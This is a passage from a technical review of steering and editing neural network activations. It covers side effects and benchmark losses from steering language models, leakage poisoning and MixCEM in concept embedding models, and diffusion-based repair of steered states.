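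2. Pick five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generate four answers at each, for 96 prompts. The prompts range from "Book me a flight" to coding problems and complaints from angry customers.
3. Have another language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt p and measured behaviour j, fit a straight line to the ratings as the strength changes.

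If β̂ is the slope of that line and w is the width of the range of strengths, the size of the side effect of behaviour i on behaviour j is

$$\Delta_{ij}=w_i\cdot\frac1{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96}\hat\beta_{ijp}$$

Suppose the researchers steer initiative between −0.02 and 0.02, and the fitted rating for giving examples rises from 1.9 to 2.3. The slope is 10 and the steering range is 0.04 wide, so the entry is 0.4. This is the change from the strongest push against initiative to the strongest push towards it. Starting with the unsteered model and pushing in only one direction would produce about half that change.

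A complete matrix took about 128,000 answers per model. Ong and colleagues treated an entry as zero unless it passed a significance test corrected for the thousands of entries. On Gemma-3-4B, 33% of entries passed, compared with 49% on Gemma-3-12B and 50% on Qwen2.5-7B, so steering one behaviour typically changed between 22 and 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest change on Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative.

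### A shared pattern and its exceptions

About 64% of the variance in each matrix comes from a single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Edits that increase initiative and examples tend to reduce punchiness and minimal answers, and vice versa. Two results count against the explanation that the judge confuses length with many different virtues. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern in the ratings accounted for only 9 to 10% of the variance. And when Ong and colleagues removed the relation between length and ratings, the shared pattern became slightly more dominant.

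Much of this trade-off is hardly collateral. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards minimal answers reduced the rating for examples by 0.92 points, as expected, because a minimal answer has little room for examples. The matrix counts such changes too, so the share of coupled pairs is an upper limit on the share with detectable collateral change. The researchers did check pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in unsteered text, and found them no more common among the significant couplings than among all pairs. Outright contradictions are therefore an unlikely source of most couplings, but the check doesn't cover behaviours that overlap only partly. The elaborate-terse pattern doesn't explain everything either, since most of the effect lay outside it in 43 to 50% of the significant couplings.

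In 18 to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The simple geometry described earlier can't produce this, because its side effects depend on dot products and covariances, which are the same in either order. Opposite signs must have another cause, such as later layers responding differently to the two edits, or a mismatch between the direction used to steer a behaviour and the direction the model uses to detect it.

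For the same reason, no measure of similarity between two steering directions can predict such pairs correctly. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in the effects of behaviours held out from the fit. The best of several variants explained 23%, but the best variant differed between models, so choosing it would require already knowing the matrix one was trying to predict.

### Forecasting from natural states

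Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses only unsteered text. They train a linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour j, four or five layers after the point of steering, and a linear map W that predicts the later hidden state from the earlier one. The forecast effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is the dot product of Wvᵢ and rⱼ, where vᵢ is the steering direction for behaviour i. Because the forecast uses a steering direction for one behaviour and a probe for the other, it can change if the two are swapped.

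Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right in 68, 78 and 71% on the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50 to 58%. Raw cosine similarity was right in 66, 75 and 67% of the cases it flagged, and the difference from the forecast was within the margin of error. The forecast had a clearer advantage in ranking the side effects of a newly steered behaviour, where its average correlation with the measured ranking was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. A list of the behaviours that usually change most, whichever behaviour is steered, was better than the forecast at finding the largest effects, but compiling it requires many steering experiments.

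The researchers also steered the models and gave the natural-text probes the real change in the hidden state instead of the predicted one. The correlations were still only 0.33 to 0.45. When they fitted new readouts to changes measured during steering, the correlations for held-out edits rose to between 0.65 and 0.70, so the steered states contained information about side effects that the original probes missed. This fits the earlier concern that probes trained on natural states misread edited ones, but it doesn't prove it, because the new readouts also had the advantage of learning directly from measured side effects.

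### What random directions show

Ong and colleagues found that pushing states in random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of the median side effect. They used 7.5 times the calibrated strength, so a weak push doesn't explain the small change. On Gemma-3-4B, where the calibrated strength was usually 0.02, this would mean adding a vector 15% as long as a typical state. The result suggests that side effects don't come simply from pushing states away from natural ones.

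Random vectors usually produce less natural states than learned vectors of the same length, so the random-vector control is evidence against the broad claim that any sufficiently unnatural state causes side effects.

The control was very small, however, with six matrix entries and one random seed. Even a learned direction does not significantly change about two-thirds of the other behaviours on Gemma-3-4B. If the six entries were an independent random sample, a typical learned direction would have a 9% chance of affecting none of them. The result also does not rule out the narrower claim that unnatural states cause side effects when the edit pushes them in a direction the later layers use. A random vector may largely miss such directions.

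Ong and colleagues calculate each entry by fitting a straight line to the ratings across steering strengths, which makes this claim harder to test. Suppose steering towards or away from humour pushes the model out of its natural region and makes it equally less thorough both ways. The ratings then peak at zero strength and the fitted line is flat, so the matrix shows no effect. Damage from leaving the natural region could easily have this shape. The researchers looked for curves and found only small ones, but they checked only the significant entries, which exclude those where a symmetric loss had left the line flat. They also restricted the strengths to a range with acceptable text, which removed the edits most likely to show general damage.

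The matrix shows that learned edits change other behaviours even while the text remains fluent, and that these changes grow roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit. A direct relation between the behaviours explains this near-linear growth more simply than hidden states leaving their natural region, which should produce little effect at first and a sudden increase later.

### Accuracy on general benchmarks

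Other audits test whether a steered model can still do unrelated tasks. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Given a request such as "be funny", it generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and chooses values for those features. The researchers used 14 such requests with 171 MMLU questions on two Llama models. They compared Auto Steer, adding the request to the prompt, and doing both together. A language model rated behaviour and coherence out of 5.

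| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Neither | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | Neither | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Prompting preserved accuracy but changed the behaviour very little, so the comparison with Auto Steer isn't between equally strong edits. On the smaller model, the combined method changed the behaviour more than Auto Steer alone but did less damage to both coherence and accuracy, so the amount of behavioural change can't by itself explain the damage. Perhaps a prompt asking for humour moves the model into a context where a push towards humour is less out of place.

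The damage also depended on the requested style. Llama 8B's accuracy was 60.8% when Auto Steer made it concise, but 32.2% when Auto Steer made it humorous and 24.7% when Auto Steer made it educational. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model omitted the required answer tag, which often happened in incoherent text. Part of the decline may therefore have occurred because the model failed to finish the task properly, not because it lost knowledge.

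*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports an even larger decline from steering with single features. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-3-12B scored 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% when steered with three different features, one at a time. Two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steered model probably often failed to choose a valid option.

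Not every method has this effect. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the hidden state within a plane instead of adding a vector to it. Benchmark accuracy generally held up at angles around the full circle, and in many cases exceeded the unsteered model's. The main exception was the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which lost accuracy at angles between 160 and 280 degrees. The paper attributes this to several features sharing the plane. Scores on the mathematics benchmark also fluctuated because they depended on how the model formatted its answers.

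### Steering compared with prompting

Yang and colleagues built the broadest of these comparisons, SteerScope, which covers 23 methods. Nineteen edit hidden states, two add instructions to the prompt and two change the model's weights. They tested these methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, mostly with 500 concepts. Of the 15 metrics, one measures how clearly answers express the target concept, eleven measure side effects, and three measure how well a method transfers to other languages and how much it depends on its training data. The side-effect metrics cover fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction-following, truthfulness, social bias and refusals. *SteeringSafety* (2025) mainly examines how steering can unintentionally change safety-related behaviours.

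A composite score summarises the eleven side effects. After reversing any metric for which lower is better,

$$\text{composite}=\frac1{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{unsteered score}_j-\text{steered score}_j}{\text{range}_j}$$

A composite value of 0.10 means that the metrics fell by an average of 10% of their range. The composite can be low even when there is a serious failure. If steering reduced accuracy in mathematics from 60% to zero and changed nothing else, the composite would be only 0.055.

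No method that edits hidden states expressed the concept more clearly than Prompt Steering, the better prompting method, without a worse composite score. In Prompt Steering, a language model writes a short instruction for each concept. The strongest editing method was A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and adjusts how strongly it applies that direction at each token. A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 and 1.30 points on the two models, with composite scores of 0.11 and 0.12. It did better than Prompt Steering on AxBench's overall score, so counting a wider set of side effects changed which of the two ranked higher.

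A-PSR expressed concepts more strongly than Prompt Steering did. The overall result still held under most weightings of the metrics. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them, no other method beat Prompt Steering on both concept expression and side effects. When the weights favoured just a few metrics, the figure was 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

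Prompting is a useful comparison because the network produces the hidden states from a prompt, whereas steered states almost surely match no prompt. The table shows how each method, at its selected strength, changes the three AxBench ratings for 50 concepts and English prompts. DiffMean adds the difference between two averages, and LoRA fine-tunes a small set of extra weights.

| Model | Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
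|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompt Steering | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| | Fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| | LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| | A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| | DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt Steering | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | Fixed instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| | LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

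The fixed instruction is to mention the concept even if doing so makes no sense. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced relevance by 0.51 points, more than twice as much as A-PSR, although it left the hidden states unedited. Forcing an unrelated topic into an answer is therefore enough to reduce its relevance, even without an unnatural hidden state.

Fluency, by contrast, barely changed with either kind of prompt, but DiffMean reduced it considerably while expressing the concept much less. Unnatural hidden states could explain this difference, but so could training, since the models have had extensive training in following instructions fluently and none in processing an added vector. LoRA, which changes a model's weights instead of its hidden states, also reduced fluency on the larger model, by slightly more than A-PSR did.

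SteerScope also includes a random control, which calculates DiffMean's vector after shuffling the labels for which examples contain the concept. With this control, relevance and fluency fell by no more than 0.03 points on either model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength to maximise the overall score, which for a meaningless direction favours a strength that does little harm. Edits of equal strength may also move the hidden state by different distances.

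Stronger steering generally caused more side effects. It also tended to express the concept better, but only up to a point. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that expression of the target behaviour rises with steering strength and then falls.

At low strengths, some edits improved scores they weren't meant to affect, including MMLU accuracy on Gemma-2-2B. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, these gains disappeared or became losses. Added noise would be unlikely to help in one direction and hurt in the other, so they attribute the gains to a relation between the steered concept and the tested ability. Distance from natural states could still contribute, since a small edit might bring some states closer to natural ones. The validity curve in *Why Steering Works* allows for this.

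The side effects also depended on the prompt's language. Yang and colleagues compared English prompts with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish translations, keeping each method's strength the same. On Gemma-2-2B, DiffMean's effect on the concept hardly changed, but its average loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Prompt Steering's loss stayed below 0.02. Overall, fluency losses were larger in the other languages for 9 of 13 methods, and relevance losses were larger for 11. Auditors who test only in English could therefore approve an edit that does much more damage in other languages.

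### Judges, model size and missing distances

Most of these results depend on language models as judges. In Ong and colleagues' audit, a second judge from a different model family agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93. One of the researchers also rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours by correcting a language model's draft ratings, without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's reached the preset standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours. For the AxBench ratings, Yang and colleagues cite a test with five people in which the judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another, but both correlations were below 0.6. Averaging thousands of answers reduces random errors in the ratings, but it doesn't help if the judge consistently mistakes one behaviour for another.

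It is also unclear how the results apply to the largest current models. Steering requires access to hidden states, so independent researchers mostly use open models, and the cross-effect matrix and SteerScope cover only models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Model size had no consistent effect in these studies. Auto Steer reduced accuracy less in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion-parameter one, but Gemma-3-12B had more coupled behaviours than Gemma-3-4B. Developers can audit their own larger models, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet, but that model dates from 2024 and the study covered 29 features out of millions. The researchers suggested that adding a constant might produce "ungrammatical" internal states but didn't test this.

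None of the audits measured how far the steered states lay from natural ones. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) comes closer than most because it includes measures of activations, such as whether the hidden state moves in the direction of the steering vector and whether that direction interferes with those used for other abilities. A state can score well on both measures and still lie outside the natural range.

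Steering strength is a poor measure of how far an edit moves a hidden state from the states a model normally produces. Ong and colleagues used vectors 2 to 10% as long as a typical state on Gemma-3-12B and 30 to 80% as long on Qwen2.5-7B, yet found significant coupling in about half the pairs on both models. This could mean that distance matters little, or that Gemma's states share a large common component, so that even 2% of their total length is large compared with the differences between them. An audit would have to save the hidden states and measure the distances directly to tell which explanation is right.

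## Trials of learned concept embeddings as a safeguard

A network's later layers are more likely to process an edited state correctly if they were trained on similar states. Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned the later layers of already trained X-ray networks on edited states. Networks that use concept embeddings are instead trained on such states from the start. The network learns to produce one vector, or embedding, for "concept present" and another for "concept absent", and a correction swaps one for the other. Because each vector holds many numbers, it can also carry information that the concept list leaves out. This extra information raises accuracy on ordinary images but can stop corrections from working on noisy ones.

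### Swapping one vector for another

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, proposed the design mainly for tasks with incomplete concept lists. The first part of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, h. For each concept i, two small layers compute a "present" vector c⁺ and an "absent" vector c⁻ from h. A scoring layer reads both vectors and outputs the probability p̂ that the concept is present. The network then mixes the two:

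$$\hat c_i=\hat p_i\,c_i^{+}+(1-\hat p_i)\,c_i^{-}$$

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts side by side. With 112 bird concepts and 16 numbers per vector, its input has 1,792 numbers, compared with 112 in an ordinary bottleneck model.

To correct a concept, the user sets p̂ to 1 or 0, which leaves only the vector for the correct answer. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and a photograph produces (3, 1) for "has wings" and (−1, 1) for "no wings". If the network gives wings a probability of 0.1, the mixture is (−0.6, 1), and setting p̂ to 1 changes it to (3, 1). The second number, which might reflect the animal's size, stays the same. Unlike an ordinary bottleneck model, this design keeps such extra information after a correction, so a fully corrected model can be more accurate than the named concepts alone would allow.

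Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also correct concepts at random during training, a procedure they call RandInt. In each training step, every concept has a 25% chance of receiving its true value instead of its predicted probability. The label predictor therefore trains on states that mix corrected and uncorrected concepts, like those that arise when someone corrects only some of the concepts at test time.

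However, this training sets concepts only to their true values. For an animal without wings, a random correction always selects the "absent" vector, and the "present" vector enters the mixture only to the extent that the network wrongly predicts wings. A counterfactual edit that gives the animal wings would supply the "present" vector at full strength, which the label predictor has rarely received for such an image. The safeguard is therefore better suited to corrections than to counterfactual edits.

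In a 2022 test on celebrity photographs, the label depended on eight attributes, but the concept list contained only six of them. The embedding model was about five percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. Correcting its concepts also improved its predictions, especially after RandInt training. A rival design, which added unlabelled numbers to an ordinary bottleneck, was accurate before corrections, but correcting its concepts had little effect.

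A few wrong corrections did less damage to the embedding model than to ordinary bottleneck models. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the wrong vector still carries useful information about the image. If so, part of the model's answer doesn't depend on the concept values users can see and change.

### Training on sequences of corrections

RandInt penalises a wrong label by the same amount however many corrections the model has received. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) replaced RandInt with simulated sequences of up to six corrections. A small extra network chooses which concept to correct next, and is trained to imitate an oracle that picks the concept whose true value most raises the probability of the right label. The training loss counts the label error before and after the sequence, but gives the later error 1.1ᵀ times as much weight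 after T corrections, or 1.77 times as much after six.

This model, IntCEM, improved faster than its rivals when users corrected concepts. After many corrections in random order, it outperformed an ordinary embedding model corrected in the oracle's order. Before any correction, it was slightly less accurate on the bird task (78.0% at best, compared with 79.0%) but more accurate on the celebrity task.

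Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found more leakage in IntCEM than in ordinary bottleneck models or the earlier embedding models. They suggested that leakage might be a healthy by-product in models that can accommodate it, but called for further work on its consequences.

### Leakage poisoning

In 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported a harmful consequence. Their motivating example is a noisy X-ray that an expert can still read, so the expert should be able to help the network by correcting its concepts. To test this, they trained models on clean bird photographs and then corrupted test images with "salt and pepper" noise, which sets up to 10% of an image's colour values to their maximum or minimum. They corrected randomly chosen groups of related concepts and compared the intervention curves for clean and noisy images.

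The table shows accuracy for an ordinary bottleneck model and for a post hoc one with a residual path, which connects the hidden state directly to the label.

| Groups corrected | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, noisy | Residual path, clean | Residual path, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.0% | 14.4% | 71.8% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 38.3% | 76.3% | 9.8% |
| 40% | 90.4% | 77.6% | 80.6% | 18.7% |
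| 60% | 95.4% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 86.3% | 40.6% |
| 100% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

The ordinary model's two curves meet because, once every concept is corrected, the label predictor receives only the corrected values, which are the same for a clean image and a noisy one. The residual model's curves stay far apart because the direct path still carries information from the noisy image. Concept embedding models have the same problem. They were much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, even after users had corrected every concept.

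In the two-number example, noise might change the size number from 1 to 9. Correcting "has wings" would then give (3, 9). The concept value is right, but the label predictor has never received such a vector. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

They supported the explanation with t-SNE, a plotting method that places similar states near one another. The embedding model's states for clean and noisy images formed distinct groups, even after a full set of corrections. t-SNE distorts distances, so the plot doesn't show how far off-distribution the noisy states were.

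The comparison shows that a model can have every named concept right and still give wrong labels because of what else the state contains. It is less clear that unnaturalness causes the errors. Noise could also turn the leaked information into the normal pattern for another species, giving the model a familiar but false signal. The separate groups in the plot favour unnaturalness as the explanation, though both problems could occur together.

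### A minimum standard for corrected models

The minimum requirement mentioned earlier, that a corrected model should do at least as well as an ideal classifier that knows only the corrected concepts, has the name bounded intervenability. For any set S of corrected concepts, with true values c_S, it requires

$$\mathbb E_{\text{test}}\big[\,I(x,S,c_S)_y\,\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\,P(y\mid c_S)\,\big]$$

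The left side is the average probability that the corrected model assigns to the true label y on the test images. The right side is the average probability that the ideal classifier assigns to the true label on ordinary data. Before any correction, the ideal classifier can use only the frequency of each label, so this standard is low. It rises as the user supplies more concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues state the requirement for every possible test distribution, but no model could meet it on all of them. In the earlier wings example, the standard is 0.82, but on a test set containing only penguins, the ideal classifier gives the true answer a probability of 0.1. A model whose images are too noisy to use can't be expected to do better. The standard makes sense for shifts that change the images but not the relation between concepts and labels.

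Measuring the bound is also difficult. Training an ideal classifier for every possible set of concepts would take too long, so the researchers trained one small network and hid each concept from it with probability 0.25. With 112 concepts, this hides about 28 at a time and almost never 90, which is roughly how many remain unknown when a user has corrected only a fifth of them. The network therefore probably underestimates the bound when few concepts have been corrected, which makes the test too easy to pass at that stage.

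### How MixCEM limits the leaked information

The researchers' remedy, MixCEM, separates what a concept means in general from what the network adds for a particular image. It processes an image in five steps:

1. For each concept, retrieve a global "present" vector and a global "absent" vector, which the network has learned in training and which are the same for every image.
2. Compute a residual for each of these vectors from the image.
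3. Add the residuals to the global vectors and use the sums to predict the probability p̂ that the concept is present.
4. Shrink the residuals according to the uncertainty of that prediction, and add them to the global vectors again.
5. Mix the resulting "present" and "absent" vectors using p̂, as in the original embedding model.

The fourth step uses the formula

$$c_i^{\pm}=\bar c_i^{\pm}+\big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

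where c̄ is the global vector, r is the residual and H is the entropy of the prediction in bits. The entropy is 1 when p̂ is 0.5 and 0 when p̂ is 0 or 1, so an uncertain prediction removes most of the residual. The method depends on the observation that concept predictions were less certain on noisy images.

Suppose the global vector for "has wings" is (3, 0) and a noisy image adds a residual of (0, 9). If the network gives wings a probability of 0.6, 2.9% of the residual remains, and the "present" vector is (3, 0.26). At a probability of 0.95, 71% remains and the vector is (3, 6.4). An overconfident network would therefore let through most of the harmful information.

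To reduce overconfidence in the concept predictions, the researchers apply Platt scaling after training, which adjusts the scores so that the probabilities better match how often the concepts are present. They fit the adjustment on validation images from the original task, so it may not hold for noisy images.

When a user corrects a concept, p̂ becomes 1 or 0 in the fifth step only. The fourth step must keep the network's original probability, because a corrected probability has zero entropy and would restore the residual in full.

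Training prepares MixCEM's label predictor for states without residuals. MixCEM adds a third loss to the usual label and concept losses, for predicting the label from the global vectors alone, mixed according to the true concept values. The predictor receives the same input when all concepts are corrected and the residuals shrink to zero. Training also includes RandInt and removes residuals at random. In use, the network averages its predictions over 50 samples with different residuals removed.

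### Results on clean and shifted images

The researchers compared MixCEM with seven concept-based designs and a network without concepts, averaging over three training runs. They used the complete bird and AwA2 concept lists, shorter versions with 22 and 9 concepts, CIFAR-10 and the celebrity task. The table shows label accuracy on clean images before any correction.

| Task | Ordinary bottleneck | Concept embeddings | IntCEM | MixCEM |
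|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, full list | 71.0% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 76.5% |
| Birds, short list | 56.5% | 74.4% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| AwA2, full list | 87.5% | 91.1% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| AwA2, short list | 76.3% | 90.1% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 80.1% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| Celebrities | 24.2% | 34.9% | 36.9% | 35.6% |

MixCEM lost at most about 1.4 percentage points relative to the original embedding model, and on the short lists it kept most of that model's advantage over the ordinary bottleneck. As users corrected concepts on clean images, MixCEM did about as well as IntCEM or better, and it took less time per pass through the training data on every task.

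The differences were larger on noisy images. On the short AwA2 list, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report improvements of up to about 48% over the original embedding model and 41% over IntCEM. Among the models that use information from outside the concept list, only MixCEM usually stayed near or above the estimated minimum standard. It fell below that standard on CIFAR-10 and briefly on the celebrity task, and the researchers attribute this to unreliable concept labels.

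Other shifts gave similar results. When the researchers reduced test images to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than either earlier embedding model. They also trained models to judge the sum of 11 handwritten digits, with only five of the digits available as concepts, and then tested them on photographs of house numbers. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUROC was about 31 points above the original embedding model's and 7 points above IntCEM's.

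Its states for clean and noisy images also overlapped more in t-SNE plots, especially after a full set of corrections. IntCEM's corrected states also stayed fairly close to the clean ones, and IntCEM handled noise better than the original embedding model. This fits the idea that more natural states make corrections more dependable, but the evidence is a visual comparison of a few models that also differ in other ways.

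It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from shrinking the residuals. The researchers varied the loss weights, the random removal of residuals, the calibration and the use of RandInt, but they didn't remove the entropy factor by itself. Calibration helped on noisy images, particularly with the short bird and AwA2 lists, which suggests that the entropy factor contributes. A low weight on the global-vector loss made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images.

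Corrections still worked well even when the researchers gave the concept-prediction loss no weight, so the network was not directly trained to predict concepts. The label predictor had apparently learned to use true concept values by training with them. This supports the idea behind embeddings, that later layers handle corrections well when training includes corrected states.

### Extra information or dependable corrections

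Information that remains after every concept has been corrected can help on familiar images and mislead on unfamiliar ones. A model that discards all of it is limited by its concept list. With the short bird list, this limit lowered the ordinary bottleneck model's accuracy by about 18 percentage points before corrections. MixCEM reduces this trade-off by keeping the information only when the concept predictions look reliable.

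This works less well when an image is misleading without making the network uncertain. The researchers used a bird dataset in which each species has a typical background during training and a different one during testing. These photographs can be sharp, so the network may predict the concepts confidently and keep residuals that reflect the background. On the full concept list, before any correction, MixCEM was less accurate on the changed backgrounds than three other designs, including the ordinary bottleneck. However, it stayed above the minimum standard as users corrected concepts, and on the short list it was the most accurate model.

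An expert can't correct a concept if noise hides the feature from her as well, and that concept's residual may continue to distort the label prediction. With short concept lists, correcting every concept didn't always restore MixCEM to the accuracy it had on clean images.

Corrections could also cause collateral changes, because each one replaces a whole vector, which may hold information about many other properties. In the 2022 experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained an embedding model on 28 bird concepts, then used its vectors to predict the other 84 with a linear classifier, which reached an average accuracy of 94.3%. Swapping the vector for one named concept could therefore alter the information the state carries about several unnamed ones. The vectors for other named concepts stay fixed, as under strict isolation, so the corrected combination may still be unusual.

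In related work from 2026, Huang and colleagues grouped the image filters inside each network by similarity and measured what share of the filters relevant to a concept fell into that concept's main group. On birds, the average share was 41% for an ordinary bottleneck model and 17% for an embedding model. On AwA2, the averages were 24% and 17%, while on celebrity photographs the embedding model's was slightly higher. Giving each concept its own vector evidently doesn't ensure that one compact part of the network supports it, although each figure comes from a single training run.

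### Applying the idea to a pretrained network

An ordinary pretrained network has no "present" and "absent" vectors to swap, and its later layers were not trained on corrected states. Post hoc bottleneck models provide the closest test because they start from a trained network. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested them on the bird task, using the percentile rule to make corrections.

Without a residual path, a fully corrected post hoc model identified about 84% of birds in both clean and noisy images. Adding the path raised accuracy to 88% on clean images but lowered it to 50% on noisy ones. By these figures, the model without the path would be more accurate overall if more than about one image in eight were this noisy. This estimate is rough because accuracy varied by several percentage points between training runs.

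Laguna and colleagues' edits also leave most other information from the image in the hidden state. On a noisy image, their method will probably behave more like the post hoc model with the residual path, and correcting every listed concept may not be enough.

An editor could imitate MixCEM by pulling the rest of the hidden state towards an average when the probe is uncertain. But the average is also an unnatural state, and the later layers of a pretrained network haven't learned to process it. MixCEM avoids this problem by training its label predictor on the global vectors. A pretrained network would need similar fine-tuning, which requires images with concept labels and permission to change the weights.

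Comparing intervention curves for clean and degraded inputs requires only labelled test images and no retraining. If the two curves still differ after every listed concept has its true value, something else in the edited state is affecting the answer.

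## Trials of generative and geometric models of activations

Concept embeddings prepare a network's later layers for edited states. Another approach leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the edit, using a separate model of natural hidden states. This model can make an edited state more natural, supply a path for the edit to follow, or provide natural states as targets.

### Repairing a steered state with a diffusion model

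In February 2026, *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* introduced the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), a diffusion model of a language model's hidden states. The researchers collected a billion states from the middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web pages. They did this for two Llamas, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. During training, they mixed each state z₀ with random Gaussian noise ε:

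$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\varepsilon$$

The state is intact at t = 0 and entirely replaced by noise at t = 1. Given the mixture, the GLP learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the state towards the noise. Small steps in the opposite direction then turn pure noise into a new state that resembles natural ones. The GLP processes one token's state at a time, without the surrounding text or concept labels.

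Repairing a steered state takes four steps, adapted from a method for editing images:

1. Add the steering vector, then rescale each number in the state to the units used in training.
2. Mix the result with noise in equal parts (t = 0.5).
3. Remove the noise in 20 small steps.
4. Restore the original scale and pass the state to the next layer.

More noise gives the GLP more freedom to replace whatever is unusual about the state, including changes the editor wanted.

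The GLP can repair states only as well as it models natural ones. The researchers measured this with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of states. For the smaller Llama, the best GLP's generated states scored 0.53, compared with 0.22 for two natural samples and 1.99 for reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder. For the larger Llama, which most of the steering tests used, the scores were 5.93, 2.60 and 6.91. That GLP therefore scored closer to the autoencoder than to the natural baseline, but it had a harder task because it started from noise, while the autoencoder started from real states. The researchers also describe generated states as nearly indistinguishable from real ones in plots of the two leading principal components. But the autoencoder's reconstructions looked just as natural there, so the plots don't show the difference measured by the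 Fréchet distance.

Noising and denoising an unedited state also loses some information. It raised the larger Llama's text-prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the autoencoder.

### How much of an edit survives the repair

A simplified case shows what the noise level does. Suppose natural states follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and the denoiser is perfect. Along an axis of that distribution with standard deviation s, the repair multiplies an edit by

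$$\frac{(1-t)\,s}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2s^2+t^2}}$$

and adds some random variation. At t = 0.5, an edit keeps 95% of its length if s is 3, 71% if s is 1 and 10% if s is 0.1. The repair mostly removes movement in directions where natural states hardly vary, and those are the directions that make edits along a probe's weights so unnatural.

The same property works against selective edits. In the earlier example, edema and effusion each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Starting from the average state, a doctor raises edema by 2 and leaves effusion unchanged. The table gives the average result after the repair.

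| Noise level t | Change in edema | Change in effusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no repair) | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.66 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.51 |
| 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At the noise level used in the steering tests, the repair undoes almost half of the edema correction and adds effusion that the doctor did not enter. The repaired state is more realistic, since the Mahalanobis length of the change falls from 4.59 to 1.58. But the added effusion, like that from the shortest Mahalanobis edit, is not based on this patient's image.

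Real hidden states aren't Gaussian, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the underlying problem is more general. A prior trained on natural states captures their correlations, and it will tend to restore any correlation the edit broke unless it also receives the values the user wants. The GLP doesn't receive them. The researchers suggest giving it the unedited state as well, to reduce the loss of information. This might also help it preserve the other readings.

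### Fluency at equal concept strength

The researchers tested the repair on three kinds of steering:

- 500 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features in the larger Llama, scored against published descriptions of those features.
- Vectors for three personality traits, one of them "evil", in the version of the larger Llama trained to follow instructions.
- Difference-of-averages vectors for positive or negative sentiment, in both Llamas.

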